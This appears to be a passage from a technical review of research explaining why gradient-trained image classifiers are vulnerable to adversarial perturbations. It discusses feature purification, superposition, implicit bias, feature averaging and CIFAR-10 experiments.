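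Leftover starting weights of the same length would be less dangerous. They point in a different random direction in each neuron, so even the worst-case perturbation of length 0.2 would shift the score by only about 0.3.

The direction of the dense mixture predicts the label, so the mixture is not an adversarial bug in the strict sense. If the noise along Mq is as strong as the signal, the sign of an image's component along Mq still matches the label for about 75% of images. Goh's formula gives this linear feature a usefulness of about 0.56 but a robust usefulness of −13.6 for an attack of length 0.2, so the feature is non-robust. The network could classify accurately without it.

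This may help explain Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with relabelled images. Allen-Zhu and Li conjecture that the experiment's method resembles adding dense mixtures directly to the training images. A new network could then learn a direction that also helps slightly with ordinary images.

### What depends on the random start

Allen-Zhu and Li trace the fragility to a bias of gradient descent and the sparse structure of the data. The direction of the mixture depends on the data, not on the random initialisation, so an attacker can calculate a harmful perturbation from Mq and the label without seeing the network. This would also explain why perturbations transfer between separately trained networks.

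The mixture also forms without random initialisation, which is a further argument against initialisation as the cause. Even if every neuron starts at a pure feature, continued standard training adds the other features to it. Allen-Zhu and Li illustrate this in an experiment with AlexNet on CIFAR-10.

Overfitting can't be the cause in this model either. The theorem gives near-zero accuracy under attack even with unlimited training images, weight decay and an extremely long training run.

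The data do not make a fragile classifier unavoidable, since a robust network also minimises the standard loss. But gradient descent does not produce dense mixtures on every dataset. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that it can reach the best possible robustness when the images form well-behaved clusters and a linear rule determines the labels. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) likewise treats sparsity as a key assumption. If every feature were active in every image, an attacker would have no inactive features to exploit, and adversarial training would have nothing to purify.

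Allen-Zhu and Li do not analyse other training methods, so their theorem does not show that gradient descent is worse. Other methods that make small changes according to the current correlation with the label might add the same mixture.

### How adversarial training purifies features

On ordinary images, the mixture's response is too weak for standard training to remove it. In adversarial training, attacked images produce a much stronger response, which raises the loss, so gradient descent shrinks the mixture. Allen-Zhu and Li call this process feature purification. In their account, adversarial training mostly keeps the same features and removes the small fragile part of each one.

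They prove this for a network that has already gone through standard training. Adversarial training with a one-step gradient attack then makes it robust to every perturbation of the same size (slightly below 1/√k in the theorem), including those that other attacks would find. The weights change very little. In the example with d = 10,000, removing the whole mixture would leave a correlation of 0.96 between a neuron's old and new weights.

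Purification requires the hidden weights to change, so it can't happen in lazy training. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the corresponding NTK classifier misclassifies about half of all images under a small per-pixel attack, whatever its trainable weights are. Linear classifiers and low-degree polynomials also fail. These models can't reliably set weak responses to zero while keeping strong ones.

### Weight changes in AlexNet and ResNet-34

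Allen-Zhu and Li looked for purification in networks trained on CIFAR-10. They measured the similarity of two weight vectors by the absolute cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for vectors at right angles. For most neurons, they expected

- a low similarity, such as 0.2 or less, between the random starting weights and the weights after either kind of training;
- a high similarity, such as 0.8 or more, between the weights after standard training and after further adversarial training;
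- a low similarity between different neurons.

They report this pattern in AlexNet and ResNet-34, which has 34 layers. After standard training, the ResNet-34 networks in the comparison had more than 80% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack. After adversarial training, they had more than 65% on unaltered images and more than 42% under attack. The attack could change each image by a Euclidean distance of up to 1, twice the usual limit, and also added random noise.

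The ResNet-34 experiment tested one layer at a time. The whole network was first trained adversarially. The layers before the chosen one were then frozen, and the remaining layers were given new random weights and trained in the standard way and then adversarially. Standard training of the later layers brought accuracy under attack to 0%, so the robust features in the frozen layers did not protect the later layers from becoming fragile.

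The high similarity between the two sets of trained weights fits the theorem but is weak evidence for purification. At a cosine of 0.8, 36% of the squared length of the new weights lies outside the old direction. Allen-Zhu and Li also stopped the final stage of training as soon as accuracy matched that of the first adversarially trained network, because weights can keep drifting under weight decay and two neurons can even swap roles. Longer training could therefore have produced a lower similarity.

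A cosine of 0.2 with the starting weights means that their direction accounts for at most 4% of a trained neuron's squared length, so training went far beyond the lazy regime. The neuron could still contain a harmful remnant of the starting weights, because the dense mixture in the example has a cosine of only about 0.27 with its neuron.

Another experiment varied the starting point of adversarial training. Standard training of ResNet-34 gave 93.9% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.0% under each of the four attacks in the table. The other figures show accuracy under attack, with accuracy on unaltered images in brackets.

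| Attack in training and testing | Random starting weights | Weights from standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Per-pixel, 4/255 | 61.4% (82.3%) | 61.9% (83.9%) |
| Per-pixel, 8/255 | 45.7% (71.6%) | 46.0% (73.7%) |
| Euclidean, 0.5, with noise | 59.8% (78.3%) | 60.0% (79.2%) |
| Euclidean, 1, with noise | 42.3% (64.3%) | 42.2% (65.5%) |

Adversarial training reached almost the same robustness from either starting point, so it can undo whatever fragility standard training added. This is consistent with the purification account, but the results would look the same if adversarial training replaced whole features. The attacks used only four or seven PGD steps, so AutoAttack might give lower accuracies.

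### Density of perturbations on CIFAR-10

The theory also predicts that an attack on a standard network will change very many features slightly, while an attack on an adversarially trained network will change a few features that resemble parts of real images.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by rebuilding perturbations from the features of adversarially trained networks. They used the Lasso, which looks for an accurate combination of as few features as possible. As predicted, perturbations against standard networks required more features than perturbations against adversarially trained ones. The reconstruction errors were very small, so the difference was not due to the features being unable to represent the perturbations.

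When ordinary images were rebuilt in the same way, features from adversarial training gave sparser reconstructions than features from standard training, which gave sparser ones than random features. With the first-layer features of an adversarially trained AlexNet, the example reconstructions used about 4% of the available features on average. This supports the assumption that sparse coding describes CIFAR-10 images to some degree.

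The comparison of perturbations is biased in favour of the theory. An attack follows the gradient of the network it targets, and that gradient passes through the network's own features. The features of adversarially trained networks should therefore describe attacks on those networks more easily.

The experiments test two predicted results of training: small weight changes and dense perturbations. They do not estimate the ratio k/d in a real network, or remove the mixture alone to see whether robustness returns. A more direct test would subtract the shared dense direction from the neurons of a standard CIFAR-10 network, leave everything else unchanged, and attack the modified network.

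### Simplifications in the theory

The proof covers a network with one hidden layer, fixed output weights and neurons in symmetric pairs. Allen-Zhu and Li also add random noise to the neurons' sums to smooth the gradients. CIFAR-10 classifiers have many layers, and a later layer can suppress or amplify fragile components from an earlier one. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* suggests that purification in the first layer would make a network of any depth robust. That argument assumes sparse coding and does not apply when later layers create their own fragile components, as they did in the ResNet-34 experiment.

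Allen-Zhu and Li also increase the biases by a fixed rule instead of training them. The growing bias keeps neurons inactive on images that don't contain their feature. They support the rule with measurements from a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, in which activity became sparser during standard training. They say trained biases would grow without the rule if the noise contained large enough spikes, but they leave this case out of the proof.

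The model of images is also much simpler than real photographs. Its features are orthogonal and occur independently, whereas in photographs fur, ears and eyes tend to appear together. Allen-Zhu and Li acknowledge this, and that real fragile components may differ from a uniform mixture of all features.

The numbers in the example don't carry over directly to CIFAR-10 either, because the example's images have length 1, while a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 14. Scaled to the example, the usual Euclidean limit of 0.5 corresponds to a perturbation of length 0.036, which would shift the score by only about 0.27. That would flip uncertain predictions but not reduce accuracy to 0.0%. Either the mixtures in real networks are larger than in the example, or other sources of fragility add to them.

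### Superposition

A neuron with a dense mixture responds slightly to thousands of features besides its own. Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, can also cause such overlaps. The directions for these features can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Researchers call this interference.

Interference does little harm on ordinary inputs if only a few features are active at a time. But an attacker can change many features at once. If feature i changes by δᵢ and overlaps with the target feature by εᵢ, the target's activation changes by

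δ₁ε₁ + δ₂ε₂ + ….

The calculation for the dense mixture has the same form, with 10,000 overlaps of 0.00275. However, Allen-Zhu and Li's model has as many dimensions as features, so the overlap can't come from having too few dimensions. A wider layer would not remove the mixture in that model, but it should reduce superposition if the number of features stays the same.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) connected superposition to adversarial examples. In its experiments, small networks became more vulnerable as they represented more features per dimension, but the paper made only tentative claims about how much this explains in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argued that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples and perhaps the main one.

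In one experiment, small networks learned to compress 100 artificial features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When each feature was active less often, the networks stored more features and became more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Vulnerability dropped, however, in a range where features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. These results link superposition to vulnerability in small networks, but storing more features also gives an attacker more features to change, which could raise vulnerability apart from any overlap between them.

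For their test on a real classifier, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, rather than CIFAR-10. They had no direct measure of superposition, so they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that reconstruct a layer's activity from a few entries in a learned dictionary. The autoencoders were more accurate on adversarially trained classifiers, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. But if such classifiers ignore faint patterns, their activity may also be simpler and so easier to reconstruct.

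Gorton and Lewis also counted active dictionary entries. In the last stage of the network, the average number rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under a one-step attack. The increase under PGD fits the interference account. However, they had no way to change superposition in a real network, so they could not measure how much of the network's vulnerability it causes.

### Superposition and adversarial training

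Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, offers an explanation that conflicts with feature purification, Allen-Zhu and Li's account in which adversarial training keeps the features but removes their fragile components. Elimadi used the same kind of small network with 30 strong features (scaled by 6) and 70 weak ones (scaled by 0.2). After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly the 70 weak features.

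The design of the experiment makes this outcome likely. The attack could be 10% as long as the average input, which is several times the largest possible value of a weak feature, so an attacker could completely overwrite any such feature. The network also had to reconstruct its input rather than predict class labels.

Both processes could happen in one classifier. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) analyses data that contain separate robust and non-robust features. In its two-layer convolutional network, standard training leads to a non-robust solution, while adversarial training leads to a robust one. On such data, robustness can require a network to stop relying on some features entirely, rather than just purify them.

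Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, question whether adversarial training reliably reduces superposition at all. They used sparse autoencoders to find how a layer divides its total activity among features, and calculated

F = e^H,

where H is the entropy of the division. If 100 features have equal shares, F is 100; if a few features dominate, it is much lower. Superposition is then F divided by the number of neurons.

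In experiments by Bereska and colleagues, adversarial training sometimes increased F while making the network more robust. F tended to rise when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity, and to fall when the task was hard or the network was small. They found this pattern across several network designs and datasets, including ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. Their measure depends on how well the autoencoder recovers the features, but the results are evidence against a simple rule that less superposition means more robustness.

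### A direct test on CIFAR-10

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) deliberately created superposition in CIFAR-10 classifiers by inserting a narrow layer of two to ten dimensions just before the ten class scores. With fewer than ten dimensions, the directions for the ten classes must overlap.

If attacks exploit this overlap, an attack that turns a truck into a car should also change the scores of unrelated classes in a predictable way. Stevinson and colleagues predicted these changes from the last layer's weights and compared them with the changes that each perturbation caused. They left out the original and target classes, since an attack changes those scores by design. The table gives the average correlation between the predicted and actual changes for a vision transformer, which processes an image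 as a sequence of patches, and for two other designs. The last two rows give the transformer's accuracy.

| Dimensions in the narrow layer | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, vision transformer | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Correlation, ResNet-50 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Correlation, MLP-Mixer | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Accuracy, unaltered images | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
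| Accuracy, attack of 2/255 | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

The overlap between classes clearly shapes the attacks when the layer is narrow, but it does not determine whether they succeed. With ten dimensions, the classes overlap much less, yet accuracy under attack is only about two percentage points higher. Of the images that the network classifies correctly without an attack, about 20% are still classified correctly under attack with two dimensions, and only 15% with ten. Stevinson and colleagues argue from the nearly constant accuracy under attack that vulnerability does not simply reflect reduced capacity. This result also shows that reducing superposition in the last layer leaves the classifier about as vulnerable as before.

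Earlier layers may contain superposition that this experiment did not control. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. A standard ResNet-50 has 2,048 dimensions before its last layer, which is more than enough to separate the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

Training can still confine a network to fewer dimensions than it has available. In vision transformers without a narrow layer, increasing weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 reduced the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variation from 29 to 6, while the correlation between expected and actual attack patterns rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay could therefore remove leftover starting weights while increasing interference between learned features. The correlations only describe the pattern of the attacks, so they don't establish that stronger weight decay made the networks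 easier to fool.

In the same experiment, networks trained on CIFAR-10 from five random seeds developed similar overlaps between classes, with correlations from 0.99 for two dimensions to 0.80 for ten. Classes that look alike, such as cat and dog, ended up close together, so the data, rather than the random initialisation, largely determined the arrangement. Stevinson and colleagues got a different result when they started from a transformer pretrained on millions of other images. This network classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and the classes settled at roughly equal distances in an order that varied at random between runs.

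## Why gradient descent settles on fragile solutions when robust ones exist

In Allen-Zhu and Li's model of images, a robust network fits the training data as well as a fragile one, yet standard training finds the fragile one. Other researchers have proved similar results for simpler kinds of data and attribute them to implicit bias, a training method's tendency to reach some solutions that fit the data rather than others. In most of their proofs, the result does not depend on the particular random starting weights, so the fragility comes from gradient descent and the arrangement of the data. With finer labels or another kind of neuron, the same procedure can find robust networks.

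### Margin maximisation

Suppose a network for two classes predicts the sign of its score N(x). The logistic loss never reaches zero, so even after the network classifies every training image correctly, gradient descent can lower the loss by making the scores larger in magnitude. Without weight decay, the weights therefore keep growing. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, multiplying all the weights and biases by the same positive number does not change the predictions, so the predictions depend only on the direction of θ, the vector of all weights and biases. This direction can converge while the length of θ grows.

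Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li, and separately Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky, worked out which directions are possible. Their theorem concerns gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the loss becomes small enough for every training image to be classified correctly, the direction approaches a point that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions (known as KKT conditions) of the problem

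minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ · N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training image.

The quantity yᵢ · N(xᵢ) is the image's margin. Solving this problem gives the largest margin for a given size of weights, although a KKT point need not be the best solution. According to the conditions, each hidden neuron's weight vector has the form

wⱼ = vⱼ · Σ λᵢ yᵢ aᵢⱼ xᵢ,

where vⱼ is the neuron's output weight and aᵢⱼ is 1 if the neuron is active on image i and 0 if it isn't. Each λᵢ is zero or positive, and only images with a margin of exactly 1 can have a positive λᵢ. The formula has no term for the starting weights, because their share of θ shrinks to nothing as the learned part grows. That growth is very slow, so leftover starting weights can still matter in a real training run.

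For a linear classifier, the distance in pixel space from an image to the class boundary is |w·x| / ‖w‖. Maximising the margin for a given weight size also maximises this distance, and so gives the most robust linear classifier. This equivalence does not hold in networks with hidden neurons.

### A larger margin with less robustness

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) illustrates the difference with d training images in d dimensions. Image i has the value √d in position i and zero everywhere else, so all the images have length √d and are at right angles to one another. Half are labelled +1 and half are labelled −1.

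Two networks each have one neuron per image and output weights of +1 or −1. In the first, each neuron has a bias of −1, so it activates only when its weighted sum exceeds 1. The second has no biases. Both networks give every training image a margin of exactly 1.

| | With thresholds | Without thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of neuron j | 2xⱼ/d | xⱼ/d |
| Bias | −1 | 0 |
| Perturbation that changes the class | at least √d/2 | at most 2√2 |
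| The same for d = 3,072 | at least 27.7 | at most 2.8 |

The network without thresholds achieves the same margin with smaller weights and biases, so it is better by the standard of margin maximisation. But it is about ten times easier to fool at the dimension of CIFAR-10 images. On any training image, one neuron recognises the image and all the others have a sum of exactly zero, so the slightest increase activates them. An attacker can raise all 1,536 neurons of the opposing class by a tiny amount each, which together is enough to outweigh the one that recognises the image. Thresholds prevent this, but they require larger weights. Allen-Zhu and Li's more robust classifier also relies on thresholds to suppress weak responses.

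Neither network is necessarily what gradient flow would produce on these images. The comparison establishes only that margin and robustness can conflict.

### Nearly orthogonal images

The main theorem of Vardi and colleagues covers the networks that gradient flow does produce. Suppose there are m training images of length √d, each class makes up at least a fraction c of them, and the inner product of any two images is at most p in absolute value. If

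m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)),

then for every KKT point there is a vector z, proportional to Σ yᵢxᵢ, that fools the network on every training image. The attacker subtracts z from images with label +1 and adds it to images with label −1. Its length is at most of order √(d/(c²m)), which is small compared with √d when there are many images.

The proof first shows that every image has a margin of exactly 1. Subtracting z from an image with label +1 doesn't increase the contribution of any neuron with a positive output weight, and it makes the neurons with negative output weights lower the score by at least 2 more. The score therefore falls from 1 to −1 or less. A robust network exists for the same data if no inner product exceeds d/2. It has one neuron per image and withstands any perturbation up to √d/8.

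The result holds for any number of neurons and any starting weights from which gradient flow reaches a small enough loss. The direction of the perturbation z depends only on the training images, so z also fools other networks trained on them. This is one reason perturbations can transfer even between networks that start from different random weights.

In experiments, Vardi and colleagues drew points at random from a sphere in d dimensions, with d between 100 and 1,000, and gave them random labels. They used up to d^1.5 points, far more than the theorem allows. A perturbation much shorter than √d along a single direction still changed the predicted class of every point on or close to the margin, a group that included at least 92% of the points. Networks with 100 and 8,000 neurons were about equally fragile. However, to approach a KKT point, the researchers had to raise the learning rate repeatedly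 and train until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, which is much longer than anyone trains an image classifier.

The labels were random, so no pattern in these data could predict the label of a new point. The perturbation reflected the training set, but it wasn't a useful feature. Transfer between networks trained on the same images therefore doesn't by itself show that a perturbation contains a non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment avoids this problem by measuring accuracy on new photographs.

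### From single images to clusters

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the theorem to new images and much larger training sets. The data form k clusters, each with a label and a centre μⱼ of length √d, and images are scattered around each centre with normally distributed noise. Only the centres, not the individual images, must be nearly orthogonal.

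With at least k · ln²(d) training images, every KKT point classifies nearly all new images correctly, even if the network has far more weights than there are images. The same bias that prevents harmful overfitting also makes the network fragile. One vector, proportional to

Σ yⱼ μⱼ,

fools it on nearly all new images, with a length of at most order √(d/(c²k)), where c is now the smaller class's share of the clusters. A network with one neuron per cluster and suitable thresholds would classify just as well and withstand perturbations up to √d/8.

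Here the harmful direction does predict the label. Frei and colleagues prove that a linear classifier with Σ yⱼμⱼ as its weight vector is correct on nearly all images. Ilyas and colleagues would call this direction a useful, non-robust feature.

They also compare the network with the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new image the label of the closest training image. When the clusters are tight, an attacker needs a perturbation of order √d to fool this rule. This very simple method therefore classifies the data robustly, while a ReLU network trained by gradient flow does not.

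### How averaging features makes them fragile

KKT points describe the limit of infinitely long training. In *Feature Averaging*, Binghui Li, Zhixuan Pan and colleagues analysed gradient descent over a finite number of steps and found that each hidden neuron learns the average of all the cluster centres of one class.

The case of k exactly orthogonal clusters, with half in each class, is simple enough to work out. Let every centre have length R. The averaging network's score is proportional to

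max(0, S₊·x) − max(0, S₋·x),

where S₊ is the sum of the positive centres and S₋ is the sum of the negative ones. At a positive centre, the first term is R² and the second is zero. Now suppose an attacker adds the perturbation

δ = −t · (S₊ − S₋).

The first term falls by t · R² · k/2 and the second rises by the same amount. The score reaches zero at t = 1/k. Since S₊ − S₋ consists of k orthogonal vectors of length R, its length is R√k, and the perturbation has length

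R√k / k = R/√k.

Two centres with different labels are R√2 apart, so no classifier can keep both of them farther than R/√2 from the class boundary. A network with one neuron per cluster reaches this limit at the centres if each neuron's threshold is half its response to its own centre.

| Number of clusters, k | Averaging network, R/√k | Best possible, R/√2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 R | 0.71 R | 1 |
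| 10 | 0.32 R | 0.71 R | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.10 R | 0.71 R | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 R | 0.71 R | 22 |

Averaging does no harm when each class has a single cluster. With more clusters, the attacker can weaken the evidence for the correct class and add evidence for the other class in many directions at once. Each cluster's pattern changes by only 1/k of its full strength, but the network adds up all k changes.

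The average can therefore be a non-robust feature even though every pattern in it is large and clear. By Goh's formula, the direction S₊ − S₋ has a usefulness of 1 at the cluster centres and a robust usefulness of 1 − ε√k/R, which is negative once ε exceeds R/√k. Gradient descent makes this fragile combination from patterns in the data, so on this account a network could have non-robust features even if the photographs contained no faint patterns.

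Gradient descent produces averages because nothing in the early updates favours one cluster over another. The theorem assumes very small starting weights, so all the scores begin near zero and every image has about the same influence. Because of the noise, each neuron is active on at least some images from every cluster. Those images pull a neuron with a positive output weight towards all the positive centres and push it away from the negative ones. A ReLU neuron then keeps receiving similar updates from every positive cluster, and it only needs to respond to positive images in general to fit the label. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, by contrast, rising thresholds make a neuron inactive on most images that lack its dominant feature.

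The formal conditions require the dimension d to be at least of order k¹⁰, which for ten clusters means about ten billion if we set the unspecified constant to 1. The simulations by Li, Pan and colleagues suggest that averaging doesn't depend on this condition, since it also occurred with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image.

However, averaging over ten clusters would not explain fragility at the usual Euclidean perturbation limit of 0.5. If cluster centres had the same Euclidean norm as a typical CIFAR-10 image, about 14, an attacker would need a perturbation of size 14/√10, or about 4.4, to fool an averaging network. The network would have to average about 800 orthogonal clusters to bring this down to 0.5.

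### The effect of finer labels

If coarse labels permit averaging, finer labels might prevent it. Li, Pan and colleagues proved this for their clusters. They trained a network to classify inputs by cluster, then combined its outputs into the original two classes. Each neuron learned a single cluster centre, and the resulting classifier withstood perturbations of order √d, the best possible up to a constant factor.

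When a network is trained on cluster labels, a neuron that belongs to cluster 1 raises the loss if it responds to cluster 2, even when both clusters have the same original label. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the loss by separating the two clusters.

The finer labels don't force a network to be robust. For example, suppose each cluster's neuron has weights equal to the sum of all the centres in its class, with its own centre counted twice. Each image's own cluster still gets the highest score, and the loss is almost zero, but a perturbation of order √(d/k) makes the network misclassify nearly all images. Gradient descent avoids this fragile solution because its implicit bias favours robustness here, although the same bias reduces robustness when the labels are coarse.

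### Two labels and ten labels on CIFAR-10

Li, Pan and colleagues tested both predictions on CIFAR-10 by merging the first five classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer) into one group and the other five into another.

To look for averaging, they replaced the last layer of a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10 with a small two-layer ReLU network, like the one in their theory. They trained only this small network, once with the two group labels and once with the ten class labels. They defined the "centre" of each class as the average input to the small network over images of that class. They then measured the cosine of the angle between these centres and the trained weights.

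With two labels, the weights for a group were about equally similar to all five of its classes, whereas with ten labels, each set of weights was similar mainly to one class. This agrees with the theory, but the pretrained layers had already learned to separate the ten classes, which made this result more likely. It is still unknown whether a network that learns from pixels would average patterns in the same way.

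The robustness test used complete ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch with either two or ten labels. The ten-label networks' scores were converted into a two-way decision by adding the five scores for one group and subtracting the five for the other. Under PGD attacks with a range of Euclidean limits, the ten-label networks were more accurate on this two-way task than the two-label networks as the attacks grew stronger. The result was the same on MNIST with odd and even digits as the two groups.

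Finer labels may help for reasons other than less averaging, since they also give the network more information about each image and lead it to learn different features. The comparison also used PGD but not AutoAttack.

The more basic limitation is that standard training on CIFAR-10 already uses all ten labels and still produces fragile networks. If averaging causes this fragility, the network must be averaging patterns within each class, such as different breeds, poses and backgrounds, for which CIFAR-10 has no labels. Li, Pan and colleagues similarly conjecture that networks combine many local, meaningful features into one fragile feature. They cite other studies in which labels for the parts of objects made recognition more robust.

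### Many weak patterns against a few strong ones

In feature averaging, all the patterns are equally strong. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Binghui Li and Yuanzhi Li consider images with both strong and weak patterns. A few patches of each image contain a strong pattern for the class, such as a cat's ear, and most of the others contain a weak one, such as a texture that looks like noise to people. An attacker can overwrite the weak pattern within the allowed limit but can't remove the strong one.

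Either pattern is enough to classify every unaltered image, so the loss has both robust and fragile minima. Standard training reaches one kind or the other depending on how fast the network learns each pattern.

Li and Li use a convolutional network whose neurons respond in proportion to the cube of their input while that input is small. Let A be a filter's component along the strong pattern and B its component along the weak one. Early in training, each step then increases them by amounts proportional to

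(Σ α³) · A² and (Σ β³) · B²,

where α and β are the strengths of the two patterns, and each sum runs over the patches that contain the pattern. In a simulation with 16 patches, one patch had a strong pattern with α = 2 and the other fifteen had a weak pattern with β = 1. The two sums are 8 and 15, so the weak pattern grows faster because it appears so often.

The lead soon becomes decisive. If both components start at the same small value s, their approximate size after time t is

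A = s / (1 − 8st) and B = s / (1 − 15st).

B becomes very large as t approaches 1/(15s), by which time A has only about doubled. The network can then classify the training images with the weak pattern alone, so the loss is small, the updates shrink and the strong pattern stays mostly unlearned. In the simulation, the network reached perfect accuracy on unaltered images and zero accuracy under an attack of size 1.2, which exceeds the weak pattern's strength but not the strong one's.

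Which pattern grows faster depends on the assumption about the data. If the single strong pattern had α = 2.5 instead of 2, its sum would be 15.6 and it would grow slightly faster than the weak pattern. Random initialisation could also reverse the order, but only if the largest starting component along the strong pattern were nearly twice as large as the one along the weak pattern. This is unlikely with the simulation's 100 filters.

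Under adversarial training, the same network again relied on the weak pattern for roughly the first 150 of 1,000 epochs. Once it responded strongly enough to that pattern, the attack overwrote the pattern in every training image, so gradient descent could learn nothing more from it. The network's response to the strong pattern kept growing, and it eventually relied mainly on that pattern instead.

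For CIFAR-10, Li and Li reconstructed images from the features of a standard network and of an adversarially trained one, much as Ilyas and colleagues had done. They then trained new WideResNets for 200 epochs and recorded their accuracy on each set of reconstructions. Under standard training, the new networks mainly learned the features of the standard network. Adversarial training suppressed those features and strengthened the features of the adversarially trained network. Results were similar on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

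These experiments confirm a preference but don't test the explanation for it. A standard network would probably recognise features taken from another standard network, whatever made both learn them. Testing the explanation would mean measuring how strong and common the patterns are in real images, or changing their frequency and checking whether the preference reverses.

### Neurons that lead gradient flow to robust solutions

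In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024), Hancheng Min and René Vidal kept the clustered data but replaced the ReLU with a polynomial ReLU, which raises a neuron's positive sum to a power. Gradient flow then tends to align each neuron with a single cluster centre. The resulting classifier is accurate and withstands attacks whose size is a fixed fraction of the distance between clusters, however many clusters there are. They also report that polynomial ReLU networks with one hidden layer were much more robust than ReLU networks on real datasets.

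In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) made the result more precise for data from a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), here normally distributed clusters with orthogonal centres of length 1. They determined the largest Euclidean attack that any accurate classifier can withstand, then proved that gradient flow with a polynomial ReLU finds a classifier this robust without training on adversarial examples.

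The example with centres of length R helps to explain why the power matters. Suppose a network has one neuron per cluster and no thresholds. At a centre, the matching neuron's response is 1 and all the others are 0. An attacker lowers the matching response by a and raises the opposing ones by s₁, s₂ and so on, which takes a perturbation of length

R · √(a² + s₁² + s₂² + …).

With ordinary ReLU neurons, the class changes when the opposing responses add up to 1 − a. Spreading the change over all k/2 opposing clusters shortens the perturbation, to a minimum length of R/√(1 + k/2). If the network squares each response, the class changes only when the squares add up to (1 − a)², so spreading the change no longer helps. The perturbation must then be at least R · √(a² + (1 − a)²) long, which is never less than R/√2, the best possible value. For 100 clusters, squaring raises the required length from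 0.14 R to 0.71 R.

The power also affects learning. With a cubic response, for example, the updates grow with the square of the current response, so a cluster's small lead in a neuron grows, much as a feature's does in Allen-Zhu and Li's model. The network ends up similarly robust whichever neuron learns which cluster. Li and Li's network also has cubic responses near zero, but it still becomes fragile because its weak patterns are fragile on their own. A better activation can't make such patterns robust, though it can stop a network from combining robust patterns in a fragile way.

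### The slow approach to a robust boundary

Even when gradient descent converges to a robust solution, it may take a very long time to get there. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied this in about the smallest possible case. A network with two ReLU neurons learns from two points on a line, −1 and +1, with opposite labels. The best class boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from both points.

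Gradient flow converges to this boundary, and so does gradient descent. After training has made each neuron active on only one of the two points, the boundary lies at

(b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂),

where w₁ and w₂ are the neurons' weights and b₁ and b₂ are their biases. The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights and is almost never zero. The denominator grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps t. The boundary's distance from its best position therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/ln(t).

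Under a common initialisation that sets the biases to zero, the boundary starts at exactly 0. If the two starting weights differ in size, early training moves the boundary away from its best position, and it then returns very slowly. Smorodinsky and colleagues ran 10,000 trials, of which 2,368 reached a small loss. In more than a tenth of those, the numerator approached a value of at least 1, so the denominator has to reach about 100 to bring the boundary within 0.01 of its best position. With their learning rate of 0.05, this would take more than 10⁴⁰ steps.

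The random start has a lasting influence here because it determines the numerator, but the loss of robustness is modest. After 78,200 steps, the length of the CIFAR-10 schedule described earlier, the denominator would be about 10. A boundary with a numerator of 1 would then be about 0.1 from its best position, so the network would have 90% of the largest possible robustness. Slow convergence can't explain a fall to 0.0% under attack, unless the effect is much larger in deep networks than in this small one.

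Slow convergence also makes KKT theorems less informative about real classifiers, because a network trained for 200 epochs may still be far from the limit they describe, whether that limit is fragile or robust. Weight decay, which most CIFAR-10 schedules include, changes the limit by stopping the weights from growing indefinitely.

### Data assumptions and the fit to CIFAR-10

| Result | Data | Network and labels | Outcome |
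|---|---|---|---|
| Vardi and colleagues | Few, nearly orthogonal images | ReLU, two classes | Fragile |
| Frei and colleagues | Nearly orthogonal clusters | ReLU, two classes | Fragile |
| *Feature Averaging* | Orthogonal clusters | ReLU, two classes | Fragile |
| *Feature Averaging* | Orthogonal clusters | ReLU, one label per cluster | Robust |
| Min and Vidal | Orthogonal clusters | Polynomial ReLU, two classes | Robust |
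| Li and Li | Many weak and few strong patterns | Smoothed ReLU, many classes | Fragile |
| Smorodinsky and colleagues | Two points | ReLU, two classes | Robust, but slowly |

Orthogonal clusters alone don't make a solution fragile, since changing the labels or the activation makes it robust. The robustness a ReLU network can lose grows with the number of nearly orthogonal clusters that share a label. The loss disappears when each class has only one cluster, which is why two points, unlike many clusters, lead to a robust boundary.

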